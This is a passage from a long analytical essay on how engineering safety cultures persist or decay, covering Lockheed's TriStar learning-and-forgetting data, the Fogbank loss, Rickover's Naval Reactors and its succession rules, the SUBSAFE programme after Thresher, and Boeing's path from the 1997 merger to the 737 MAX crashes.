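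Promotion is also missing. When a company promotes its leaders from within, its future m comes from its current staff. Rich and his successor, Sherman Mullin, had both learned the work inside Skunk Works. The best reply to the leadership view may be that the staff had produced the leaders. That reply is weaker for companies that recruit their top managers from outside.

### How fast know-how fades

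Adherence to a standard is hard to measure, but production skill can be measured in hours of labour. Engineers have known since the 1930s that aircraft get cheaper to build with practice. A common rule of thumb was that each doubling of the number built cuts the labour per aircraft by 20 per cent. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist C. Lanier Benkard examined whether that experience lasts, using Lockheed's labour records for its L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner. The company built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, at rates ranging from four to 42 a year.

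The early aircraft followed the textbook pattern, with labour falling to 226,000 hours by number 112, about a sixth of what the first one took. Labour then rose to another peak at number 181, which Lockheed finished in March 1980. This rise could not have happened if experience simply accumulated.

In Benkard's model, experience decays, so this month's stock of experience equals last month's stock multiplied by a retention factor, plus the aircraft built last month. Benkard estimated the factor at 0.96 a month, which compounds to 0.61 over a year, so Lockheed would lose nearly two-fifths of its accumulated experience in a year without production. Adding this factor explained most of the variation that the ordinary learning curve had not. Combined with his estimate of how labour responds to experience, it implies that a one-year halt would raise the labour needed for the next aircraft by roughly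 36 per cent.

He also tested other explanations for the rise in hours per aircraft. A strike in late 1977 did not account for the lasting increase, and production was already slow before it. Lockheed had not kept idle workers on the payroll either, because hours per aircraft peaked when output was high. A new version of the aircraft, the L-1011-500, did explain part of the increase. It had a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, and because of these changes only about 70 per cent of the experience carried over. The first one needed about 25 per cent more labour than the standard model would have.

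Lockheed's union contract probably made the losses worse. When a job opened up, an existing worker could claim it by seniority, and someone else then claimed the job that worker had left. In a layoff, senior workers displaced junior ones in the same way. One opening could move as many as ten people into work they had to learn again. The company could therefore lose experience even when no workers left. Reorganising staff after a merger may carry the same risk.

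Benkard had no records of who left and who stayed, so he inferred forgetting from output and could not separate what individuals forgot from what the company lost when they left. Earlier estimates, from wartime shipyards and service franchises, implied much faster losses, so the 0.61 figure is not universal. The hours also measure how efficiently people built an aircraft. They don't show whether workers who forgot the quickest way to fit a door also became more willing to sign off a bad one.

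### Fogbank

Organizations sometimes lose a whole capability. In the 1980s the US nuclear weapons complex made a classified material codenamed Fogbank for the W76, a warhead carried by Trident submarine missiles. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the warheads, later set out to refurbish them, it could not make Fogbank. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes congressional auditors at the Government Accountability Office, who explained that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. *How the US forgot how to make Trident missiles* (Edwards, 2009) put the delay at a year or more and the cost at $69 million.

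A later finding complicates this apparent case for keeping experienced people. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead, published an account of the recovery in 2009. Its scientists traced the trouble to an impurity in one of the original ingredients. Fogbank needed the impurity, but modern purification removed it. The workers of the 1980s did not know it mattered, so they could not have written it down or taught it to an apprentice. Continuous production might have preserved the process anyway, because people would have kept using the same ingredients in the same way and would have noticed when a change spoiled a batch.

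NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, which is critical of the weapons programme, argues that officials used the loss of Fogbank and of knowledgeable staff to make the case for designing new warheads, when they only needed to make recovery a priority. The critics have a point, since the complex did recover the process. That makes the loss expensive but not permanent, at least for a material that chemists can analyse and test, whereas a lost habit of raising doubts leaves no sample to study.

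The laboratory now puts much more effort into preserving what it knows. A Los Alamos National Laboratory magazine (2026) describes a whole division that provides the information its weapons programmes rely on, along with a national research centre and a new approach to teaching weapons work. Better records would have helped with Fogbank, but not with the impurity.

The know-how matters to an engineering culture because it gives people grounds to object. An engineer who knows which failure led to a test can defend the test when a manager wants to drop it. Without that knowledge, the engineer has a weaker case and will probably lose the argument when the schedule is tight.

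### Veterans and bad habits

Experienced staff preserve whatever they have learned, including things they should not have. Diane Vaughan's account of the normalization of deviance describes insiders who have seen a departure from the standard so often that they no longer recognize it as one. Newcomers are more likely to ask about it, but a thorough apprenticeship will teach them to stop asking. In the helicopter squadron that rated its own safety culture as mature, one crew was so familiar with the work that nobody mentioned a light post.

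*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes how organisations turn past experience into routines and can then fall into a "competency trap". When a mediocre routine gives acceptable results, people use it more and become better at it. A superior method then looks worse on trial because nobody has practised it. The aircraft executives Benkard spoke to were in a similar position. They believed that disruptions to production, even those meant to improve it, could reduce productivity by upsetting workers' routines, so they left the process alone for as long as they could. That may well have been right for labour hours, but it is a poor policy if one of the routines is dangerous.

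*Cultural Inertia and Uniformity in Organizations*, by Carrillo and Gromb, presents an economic model in which the same resistance to change is useful. In the model, old and uniform organisations are slow to adopt a new culture when circumstances change, but this slowness reassures employees that skills specific to the present culture will keep their value, so they invest in them. An engineer might spend ten years mastering one company's way of analysing failures only if the company seems likely to keep using it. It is hard to encourage this investment without also slowing adaptation, because both result from the resistance to change.

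Leaders can sometimes break habits without waiting for a generation to retire. The National Research Council's *Enhancing Organizational Performance* (1997) describes how a plant manager named Daniels replaced a manager who would not give accurate information, and handed out blue flight jackets to build team spirit. Within two years the whole plant was on schedule and under budget, and morale had improved. The council credits him with drastically changing the culture. This is a single success story, and its evidence includes schedule and budget, which a sound engineering culture must sometimes sacrifice. But the speed is plausible, because in the small model a steady company covers about 70 per cent of the distance to its new settling level in the two years after a new leader changes what is enforced.

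The company that doubles every year would change faster, covering half the distance to its final level in about six months instead of 14, though that level would be lower. High turnover makes a culture easier to reform for the same reason it makes one easier to lose. A board that wants to change a company full of long-serving people may be tempted to remove many of them, and some of those people will be the only ones who know what the undocumented steps are for.

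## The view that formal authority preserves the culture: the US nuclear navy after Rickover

A new leader can stop enforcing a standard, and a board can remove the people who remember why it exists. In most companies nobody has the power to prevent either. People who think formal authority preserves a culture would remove that freedom by fixing in advance, in law or in the organisation's structure, who makes each technical decision, what that person must know, and who may overrule or dismiss them. Successors then inherit the founder's powers with the office, whatever they think of the founder.

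The US nuclear navy is the strongest case for this view because its succession went badly by almost any other standard. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the programme for more than 33 years, got rid of likely heirs and left only when forced to, at 82. Seven directors have followed him. *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Williams, 2026), a tribute by the head of the federal nuclear security agency, reports that US ships have travelled over 179 million miles on nuclear power without a reactor accident that harmed people or the environment.

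### What Rickover built

In 1946 the Navy sent Rickover, then a captain, to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn about reactors. By 1949 he held one post in the Navy's ship-design bureau and another in the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear technology. According to Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*, he had already realized at Oak Ridge that holding both posts would let him answer a refusal from one agency by saying that the other considered the request a priority. His office, Naval Reactors, put the first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, to sea in January 1955.

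Rickover interviewed every officer who wanted nuclear training and everyone who wanted a technical job at his headquarters. Candidates first had three mostly technical interviews with senior staff, according to *Naval Reactors (NR)* by Krahn, a former engineer there. The interviewers had no set questions and looked above all for intelligence, forcefulness and common sense. By the mid-1960s the office had largely stopped hiring experienced outsiders and trained recent graduates instead. The Navy normally moved its engineering officers every three or four years, but Rickover thought nobody could master a nuclear job in that time and had his officers' tours extended. This ruined their chances of promotion, so some resigned from the Navy and stayed on as civilians, while others left.

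Headquarters made the major technical decisions and wrote the specifications. Krahn calls this "technical direction" and contrasts it with the "management oversight" practised in the rest of the Department of Energy. Technical direction requires headquarters engineers as good as the contractor's best, because weaker ones would depend on the contractor's recommendations.

Rickover also had his own representatives at shipyards and manufacturers. They wrote to him privately every week, and people called them "Rickover's spies", according to the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990). Edward Beach, the submarine captain who wrote the foreword, had helped Rickover since the 1940s. At night Rickover read carbon copies of everything his staff had typed, including drafts. When his officers protested that they couldn't keep track of all their subordinates' drafts, he replied that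 they had to make sure he didn't know more about their work than they did. When corrosion fouled some reactor valves, he held four people responsible: the officer in charge of valves and pipes, the safety engineer, the submarine's project officer and the project officer at the site.

The office was responsible for each plant from first design to final disposal, so it could not pass an awkward design on to somebody else. That obligation lasts a long time. Houston (2026), the current director, told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Admiral William Houston* that the Department of Energy has only now finished clearing the Idaho site of the prototype for Nautilus's reactor. The programme still has about $7 billion in environmental liabilities.

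Accounts differ on whether anyone could tell Rickover he was wrong. Yang describes a culture in which anyone could challenge anyone, including Rickover, on a technical matter. Beach, who admired Rickover, wrote that Rickover alone had ultimate authority and that people who were slow to see this tended to lose their jobs. Beach also thought that Rickover's final interviews were capricious displays of dominance that seldom touched on engineering, and that the candidates he rejected were as good as those he accepted. Both accounts could be true if Rickover welcomed technical objections but punished anyone who disputed his control.

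Much of that control was personal to Rickover. In 1953 the Navy's engineering branch tried to end his career by passing him over for promotion to admiral. The Senate then held up the Navy's whole list of new admirals until the Navy Secretary ordered a special board, which chose Rickover. Beach considered Congress the real source of Rickover's power. A successor could not expect to inherit the goodwill he had built up with senators over 30 years.

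### The succession of 1982

Rickover meant to stay until he died. Beach wrote that Rickover eliminated each potential successor as soon as he identified one. Navy Secretary John Lehman forced him out, and his last day in charge was 31 January 1982.

President Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12344 took effect the next day. Its stated purpose, in the text published by the Reagan Library (1982), was to preserve the structure, policies and practices that the programme had already developed. It did so mainly through rules about the director:

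- The same person heads the programme's two halves, one in the Navy and one in the Department of Energy.
- The director may be a civilian or a naval officer but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion.
- The term is eight years, and the Secretaries of the Navy and of Energy can shorten or extend it only if both agree. The president approves the appointment.
- An officer who gets the job is nominated for the rank of admiral, which carries four stars.
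- The director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, and has direct access to both secretaries.
- The director's responsibilities run from research to disposal. They include setting and enforcing reactor safety standards, and a say in choosing the people who operate and maintain the plants.

Admiral Frank "Skip" Bowman, the third director after Rickover, explained the director's rank and term to Congress by saying that the job needed continuity and stature (Bowman 2003, *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*).

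Until October 1984, a president could have revoked the 1982 order without Congress. Congress then passed a provision, now in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2023), that keeps the order in force "until changed by law". In 1999 Congress created the NNSA, the agency that later struggled to remake Fogbank, inside the Department of Energy and moved Naval Reactors into it. *50 USC 2406* made the director of Naval Reactors a deputy administrator of the new agency. The director now reports to the Energy Secretary through the agency's head but keeps direct access to the secretary, and the order still applies.

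The 1999 reorganisation resembled a merger in that it gave Naval Reactors a new parent and a new layer of management. Lockheed's executives could put Skunk Works into a larger division run from Texas because its 14 rules had no force outside the company. NNSA managers cannot do the same to Naval Reactors without an act of Congress. This protection is probably the clearest advantage of law over a founder's rules.

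The order doesn't mention interviews, weekly reports or reading other people's drafts. Yet Houston still personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates a year, and headquarters still has representatives at the yards and laboratories. Directors have chosen to keep these habits, which the law gives them enough power to do but doesn't require.

### The directors and their incentives

All seven of Rickover's successors had commanded a nuclear attack submarine, according to the career histories in the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's official overview (2025). Most had also worked at Naval Reactors or on one of the boards that examine ships' crews on running their reactors.

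| Director | Took over | Time in post | Earlier job at Naval Reactors or on an examining board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinnaird McKee | February 1982 | 6 years 9 months | Naval Reactors |
| Bruce DeMars | October 1988 | 7 years 11 months | Examining board |
| Frank Bowman | September 1996 | 8 years 1 month | None listed |
| Kirkland Donald | November 2004 | 8 years | Both |
| John Richardson | November 2012 | 2 years 9 months | None listed |
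| James Caldwell | August 2015 | 8 years 5 months | Examining board |
| William Houston | January 2024 | Still in post | Both |

A director serves for eight years, which is often long enough to face the results of earlier decisions. The heavy parts of a naval reactor take four to eight years to make, so an officer on an ordinary tour could approve a doubtful forging and leave before anyone installed it.

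The job also removes most of the usual reasons to please a superior. The director already has four stars, and five of the six who have left the post retired from the Navy within about two months. A Navy Secretary who wants a submarine delivered on time can't dismiss the director without the Energy Secretary, who has little reason to care about the Navy's delivery dates. (A determined president could presumably get both to agree.)

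Richardson is the exception, having left after less than three years to become Chief of Naval Operations. Nothing suggests that the prospect of promotion affected his decisions, but his move shows that a director can leave before the term ends, and that a future director could gain from being agreeable. Another drawback of a long term is that it protects a poor director as well as a good one, although the order at least sets an end date, which Rickover never had.

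The succession is some evidence against the view that leaders preserve a culture. Kelly Johnson worked with Ben Rich for 18 years before recommending him as his successor. McKee, who succeeded Rickover in 1982, had spent only two years at Naval Reactors, in the 1960s, and came from a job directing naval warfare policy. If a founder had to groom a successor for the culture to survive, the programme should have struggled after 1982. But Rickover left a headquarters full of engineers he had selected and trained, and the order gave his successors a say in choosing their replacements. The legal explanation and the view that experienced staff preserve a culture therefore fit the outcome about equally well.

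The clean safety record makes a severe decline after Rickover unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one. By the end of 2024 the programme had accumulated over 7,600 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). *Naval Reactors Conducts Change of Command* (Randall, 2024) reports that it added a little over 800 of these in Caldwell's time, or about 95 a year. The fleet was larger in the 1980s, so at least 4,000 of the total probably came after Rickover. If the true rate of harmful accidents since then had been one in every 4,000 reactor-years, there would still have been a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. At one in every 1,000, the chance would have been 2 per cent. Naval Reactors also sets and enforces its own safety rules, so outsiders rely heavily on its account of how well it follows them.

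### SUBSAFE

Rickover's authority covered the nuclear plant but not the rest of the submarine. On 10 April 1963, USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard, 17 of them civilians. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), testimony by the admiral then responsible for the Navy's submarine safety requirements, describes the probable sequence. A pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air apparently froze and blocked the pipes.

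Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested only 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, because the tests were not allowed to delay the ship. Fourteen per cent were substandard, which gave the yard evidence that the whole vessel had more than 400 bad joints.

The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, within two months and issued the certification rules that December. It changed the rules 37 times before collecting them in a manual in 1974. SUBSAFE aims only to keep the hull from flooding and to keep the systems that control and recover from a flood in working order (Eccles, 2013, *Submarine Safety in the U. S. Navy*). Other programmes cover fire, weapons and reactors. Sullivan insisted that SUBSAFE's scope should not grow any wider, and described mission assurance, the checks meant to ensure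 a system works when it is used, as a side benefit.

To certify a submarine, the Navy requires written proof that each relevant piece of work met the rules, no matter how good the work was or who did it. The proof includes weld forms, test results, material records and any approved exceptions, with the signatures of the people who did the work. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. If someone later opens up a certified system, even for a small repair, the people who authorise, perform and test the work must all sign for it again.

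Three offices must agree before a submarine goes to sea. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, and presents the evidence. The technical authority owns the standards and decides on exceptions. A separate safety and quality office checks compliance. Any of the three can halt certification until the others resolve its objection. Auditors examine each submarine after construction or a major overhaul. They also periodically examine the organisations doing the work, including the headquarters that wrote the rules.

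At SUBSAFE's annual training, staff watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened. The training passes on some of the memory of the accident to younger workers, such as a 25-year-old welder, whereas in most organisations that memory fades as the people who hold it retire.

The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 aboard and did not have SUBSAFE certification. The programme's official ship list, complete to December 2024, shows no other nuclear submarine lost at sea. At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 20 submarines between 1963 and the end of 2024.

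The comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because the earlier period began with the primitive boats of 1915 and included hurried wartime building and training. Sullivan also thought that the programme would not have saved Scorpion. A single accident in January 2005 may be better evidence that the programme works. USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain at high speed and one sailor died, but the pressure hull held and the crew got the submarine to the surface and home. The programme's narrow scope also leaves other dangers uncovered. A shipyard worker set fire to USS Miami in 2012, and the Navy scrapped the submarine rather than repair it.

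The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held up both SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors as models for NASA, but the two distribute authority in opposite ways. SUBSAFE divides it between three offices. According to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, Bowman told Congress that the person who runs Naval Reactors is also its chief safety officer. If both arrangements work, separating the offices can't fully explain why. In both, the manager whose submarine is running late has no power to waive the standard.

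### Failures, and who found them

The best-documented lapse occurred inside SUBSAFE about 20 years after it began. In 1984 the Naval Sea Systems Command, which builds and maintains the Navy's ships, ordered a review of the whole programme. Audits then found discrepancies, and several certified components failed or caused incidents. A group of senior engineers concluded that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements. This normalization of deviance occurred even though the programme had strict rules, required evidence and held regular audits.

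The Navy found the problem before it lost a submarine, which counts in the system's favour. But the safety office became an independent organisation only in September 1985, during the review, so the division of authority that outsiders now admire is partly a fix for that problem. The review also gained urgency from an outside event, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger four months later.

In February 2014 the Navy announced that enlisted instructors at its reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had been cheating on a qualification exam. Someone had offered the answers to a sailor, who reported it. Investigators found that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years without inspections catching it. The Navy expelled at least 34 sailors. The programme tries to instil the honesty that the sailor showed, but dozens of colleagues who had gone through the same selection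 and training stayed quiet.

The falsified steel tests went on for much longer. Elaine Thomas, the metallurgist in charge of testing at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for submarine castings from 1985 to 2017. US prosecutors counted more than 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry had cast for the Navy. SUBSAFE requires signed evidence, but its auditors had been reading forged evidence for three decades. The fraud was discovered when a colleague who was training to replace Thomas noticed that some results looked wrong, and it might have continued if her successor had been less curious.

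In September 2024 the shipyard at Newport News, Virginia, told the Navy and the Justice Department that some of its welders had knowingly skipped required steps. The suspect welds were on submarines and aircraft carriers, including three ships already in service. One of the three was the submarine Hyman G. Rickover. The company said it had learned of the problem through internal reporting. The Navy judged the three ships safe to operate.

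In all three later cases a person close to the work raised the alarm, and years of audits at Charleston and Tacoma had found nothing. Formal authority mattered more afterwards. The Navy could demand records for each casting or weld, work out which ships were affected and decide whether they could sail, and no programme manager could let the matter pass without review. The law and the rules seem to make a known problem easier to deal with, but they can't make people willing to report it.

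### One mission and one customer

Few organisations resemble the nuclear navy, so its success may depend on conditions that most others lack. *Statement of Admiral Frank L. Bowman* (2000) calls Naval Reactors a "single-purpose organization". Its engineers don't have to weigh reactor safety against a new product line, and everyone there understands roughly the same machine.

The technology has also been fairly stable. The Navy tried a reactor cooled by liquid metal in its second nuclear submarine, USS Seawolf, but has used pressurised water in every nuclear ship since, so a standard written in 1970 may still make sense. This objection has limits, because the first submarine core lasted about 62,000 miles and present ones last more than a million. Engineers have made large changes, but gradually, and they can test a new design in a prototype on land before a crew depends on it.

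The lack of competition seems to me the most serious difficulty for this view. The Navy can buy nuclear ships from only two private shipyards. Rickover would rip out finished work if he merely suspected a fault, and the government paid. A commercial manager who did the same might lose the next order to a rival. Congress has in effect agreed to pay for this caution for more than 75 years, and the 1984 law may be more a sign of that support than a cause of it. If Congress lost interest, it could repeal the law or, more easily, cut the budget.

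Krahn wrote partly to answer people who thought such differences meant that nobody could learn from Naval Reactors. The rest of the Department of Energy also handled nuclear hazards with public money and no commercial rivals, yet by his account its supervision of contractors was weaker. If he is right, a protected budget and a dangerous technology do not produce technical direction unless someone also hires the engineers and gives them authority to make the final decisions.

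Hiring engineers is getting harder. In 1998 the Naval Sea Systems Command began recruiting young engineers to replace an ageing staff. It hired more than 1,000, for a net gain of only about 300, and Sullivan told Congress five years later that he was still worried about having enough people to oversee submarine work. Naval Reactors recently refuelled two Los Angeles-class submarines, its first refuellings of that class in nearly 15 years, using reactor cores that had been in storage for decades. Houston credits staff from several generations who spend their whole careers in the programme. But he told the Senate in April 2026 that attracting such people is "increasingly challenging", because other employers want them too.

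## The view that owners' goals decide: Boeing from the 1997 merger to the 737 MAX

On the view that owners' goals decide whether an engineering culture survives, engineers no longer make the final decisions once the owners stop funding their caution. Congress has long funded such caution in the nuclear navy, but shareholders have made no similar commitment. Shareholders influence engineers indirectly, through the board, which chooses and pays the top managers, and through the figures that those managers ask everyone else to improve. If the owners' goals change, the culture can decay even though most of the staff, the written rules and the regulator stay the same.

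The usual example is Boeing, which merged with a rival, McDonnell Douglas, in August 1997. Many employees and journalists believe the merged company put financial results ahead of engineering. Two of its new 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The most detailed public account of how this happened is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which begins its explanation of Boeing's decline with the merger.

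### New managers and a new head office

Boeing was the buyer, and its chief executive, Phil Condit, kept his job. Condit was an engineer who had run the early development of the 777 airliner. McDonnell Douglas's chief executive, Harry Stonecipher, became president and chief operating officer. Boeing had paid in its own shares, and people joked that McDonnell Douglas had bought Boeing with Boeing's money. The deal made Stonecipher and John McDonnell, McDonnell Douglas's chairman, Boeing's two largest individual shareholders.

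Stonecipher collected daily cash-flow reports and urged colleagues to pay more attention to financial data, according to The Seattle Times' *New bottom line is retirement* (2002). He retired that year but returned as chief executive in December 2003, when Condit resigned during a contracting scandal. By July 2004 the share price was up 30 per cent, according to Carpenter's *Stonecipher's style helps Boeing* (2004). Stonecipher told the Chicago Tribune in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing would be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". He added that it was still a great engineering firm, but that people invest in a company to make money. His remark is the best single piece of evidence that the change was deliberate.

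In February 2000 Boeing's engineers and technicians began a 40-day strike, one of the largest white-collar strikes in American history. They wanted better pay and benefits, and many also said that managers no longer respected their work. Boeing gave them much of what they asked for, which shows that they still had bargaining power.

In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle, where it designed its airliners, to Chicago. Condit reasoned that a head office beside a major factory gets drawn into day-to-day business. That may be sensible for a company with several large divisions, but the move also made top managers less likely to hear about a technical problem by accident.

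### Hart-Smith's warning and the 787

L. J. Hart-Smith, a senior engineer in Boeing's research unit, presented *Out-Sourced Profits* (Hart-Smith, 2001) to colleagues in St Louis the month before Boeing announced that it was leaving Seattle. Hart-Smith argued that a manufacturer that hands most of its work to suppliers also hands them its profits. On the DC-10, which was extensively outsourced, the suppliers made all the profits while the company that assembled it paid for the overruns.

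His explanation for why managers fail to notice this has four steps:

1. Outsourcing creates new jobs inside the company. Somebody must write a specification complete enough to serve as a contract, station inspectors at the supplier and rework parts that don't fit together.
2. Accountants cannot charge these jobs to the outsourced part, because it is no longer in-house work. They charge them as overhead to whatever the company still makes itself.
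3. The remaining in-house work then appears too expensive, so managers send more of it out.
4. People learn to write good specifications by making things, so the company gradually loses the ability to supervise its suppliers.

The last step is a form of organisational forgetting, like Lockheed's loss of production skill on the TriStar. Hart-Smith warned that a manufacturer that doesn't support its suppliers on site can perform no better than the least capable of them.

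He blamed much of the enthusiasm for outsourcing on a measure called return on net assets, which is profit divided by the value of what the company owns. For example, a hypothetical division that earns $10 million on assets of $100 million has a return of 10 per cent. If it sells a $40 million workshop and its profit falls to $8 million, its return rises to about 13 per cent. The manager can therefore meet a target for higher returns even though the company earns less.

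This gives the owners' goals view a mechanism, because the measure affects decisions throughout the company without anyone ordering engineers to lower a standard. But the paper also complicates the simple story of finance against engineering. Hart-Smith was arguing about profit, and owners who wanted profit should have welcomed his advice. He was also one of the sharpest critics of the merged company's policy, and he came from the McDonnell Douglas side. He worked in Long Beach, California, where Douglas Aircraft had built airliners before McDonnell bought it in 1967, and he dated the outsourcing there to that takeover.

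The engineers and managers who first heard the paper received it well, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003). Boeing nevertheless took outsourcing much further with its next airliner, the 787, launched in 2004. Suppliers designed as well as built large sections of it and paid part of the development cost. Around that time Boeing was already buying about 65 to 70 per cent of an aircraft's content from outside, a supplier manager told Destefani in *A Look at Boeing's Outsourcing Strategy*.

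The 787 entered service in 2011, more than three years late. *An Integrated Outsourcing Framework* calls this the longest delay to any programme in Boeing's history. By January 2015, production losses had passed $26 billion, not counting development costs. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft in January 2013 after two battery fires, and accident investigators later faulted both Boeing's safety assessment and the FAA's review of it. The 787 then carried passengers for years without a fatal crash, so the visible harm from outsourcing was mostly financial.

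Boeing did not need a merger to start outsourcing either, since it was following its industry. Kuhlmann, Reinhold and colleagues compared four aircraft makers and found that Embraer of Brazil had pioneered the practice, followed by Bombardier and later by Airbus and Boeing. Results ranged from great success to severe delays and loss of quality. How a company managed its suppliers seems to have mattered more than whether it outsourced.

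### What employees said about bad news

In July 2003 Boeing's board commissioned a review of the company's ethics after investigators found that two former managers had stolen secrets from Lockheed Martin while bidding for a rocket programme in 1997 and 1998. A team of lawyers led by former senator Warren Rudman carried it out. A consulting firm, Ethical Leadership Group, separately reviewed communication and culture and met more than 1,000 employees.

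In a Boeing press release (2003), the consultants' president said that perhaps the company's biggest problem was that many employees believed it did not encourage open and candid communication. According to the consultants' report, as quoted in HeraldNet's *Boeing told to beef up ethics efforts* (2003), employees "almost universally pine for the good old days" before the merger, many blamed any problem on one of the other companies Boeing had absorbed, and the integration of the cultures was incomplete six years later.

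These reviews are the closest thing to a survey of the merged culture before the 737 MAX, but they support the merger story less than the quotation suggests. The consultants rated Boeing's ethics programme well above average and said that many of America's largest firms had the same trouble with candour. Nobody had asked the same questions before 1997, and people often remember an earlier employer fondly. The reviews also dealt with contracting, so an employee who was afraid to report a doubtful bid might still have reported a doubtful part. A further Rudman review, which Boeing (2004) released the following March, covered the hiring of government officials and adds little here.

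### Re-engining the 737

Airbus announced the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that promised up to 15 per cent better fuel efficiency, in December 2010. In January 2011 James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737 and that a new small aircraft was probably the right answer. That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, called Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, to warn him that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing changed its mind and launched the 737 MAX in August with commitments for 496 aircraft.

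An industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion and a new aircraft about $10 billion. Critics often compare the $7 billion saving with what Boeing later paid its shareholders. The economist William Lazonick, whom the House committee cites, calculated that Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019. At the analyst's estimate, the buybacks alone would have paid for four new aircraft.

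The dates weaken the comparison, since the period Lazonick covers starts two years after Boeing decided to re-engine the 737. The buybacks in that period cannot have caused the decision, though they show how the company preferred to use its money once it had some. Airbus had also taken the cheaper route of re-engining before Boeing did. Re-engining an old design is a sign of a decayed engineering culture only if the company then refuses to deal honestly with the technical problems that result.

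The promises Boeing made to sell the aircraft are more damaging evidence. Airlines wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the new one without simulator training. Under a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing had to cut the price of each Southwest Airlines aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Any new feature that pilots would need to practise in a simulator would therefore cost Boeing money. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the penalty could have approached $400 million.

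### How MCAS failed

The MAX's larger engines, and where Boeing had to mount them, made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one, and the software could activate repeatedly for as long as that reading stayed high.

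In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots.

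In March 2016 the programme's two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Within hours of the approval, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to this learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

A mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX on 28 October 2018. It gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down until a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain's maintenance entry left out that step. The following day, another crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines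 aircraft soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

### Which findings are about culture

The House committee grouped its conclusions under themes such as production pressure and concealment, which mix different kinds of failure. To test a claim about culture, it helps to separate hazards that people knew about but gave too little weight from ordinary design errors and weaknesses in the rules.

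| Finding | Mainly about |
|---|---|
| In 2013 managers rejected a computed check on airspeed, which the 787 already had, because of its cost and the risk of requiring simulator training | Culture |
| Employees planned in 2013 to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and training | Culture |
| Boeing learned in August 2017 that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the fleet, planned to fix it in 2020 and went on delivering aircraft | Culture |
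| MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly | Design |
| The chief project engineer approved the 2016 redesign without knowing about the single sensor, the repeated activation or the 10-second test | Design and lines of authority |
| Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of the 10-second test and did not report it to the agency | Certification |
| The FAA exempted the MAX from a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings, partly because of its cost | Certification |

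A Boeing engineer asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and another employee raised faulty readings again after a test flight in June 2016. Colleagues discounted both concerns. The reliance on a single sensor could have been an honest mistake if nobody had raised the hazard, but the dismissed warnings make it evidence about safety culture as well.

The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, was responsible for approving key design decisions, but no engineers reported to him. He said he had relied on their advice. Admiral Rickover would have held Teal responsible for knowing, but at Naval Reactors Teal would also have had the staff to find out. This failure has as much to do with formal authority as with owners' goals.

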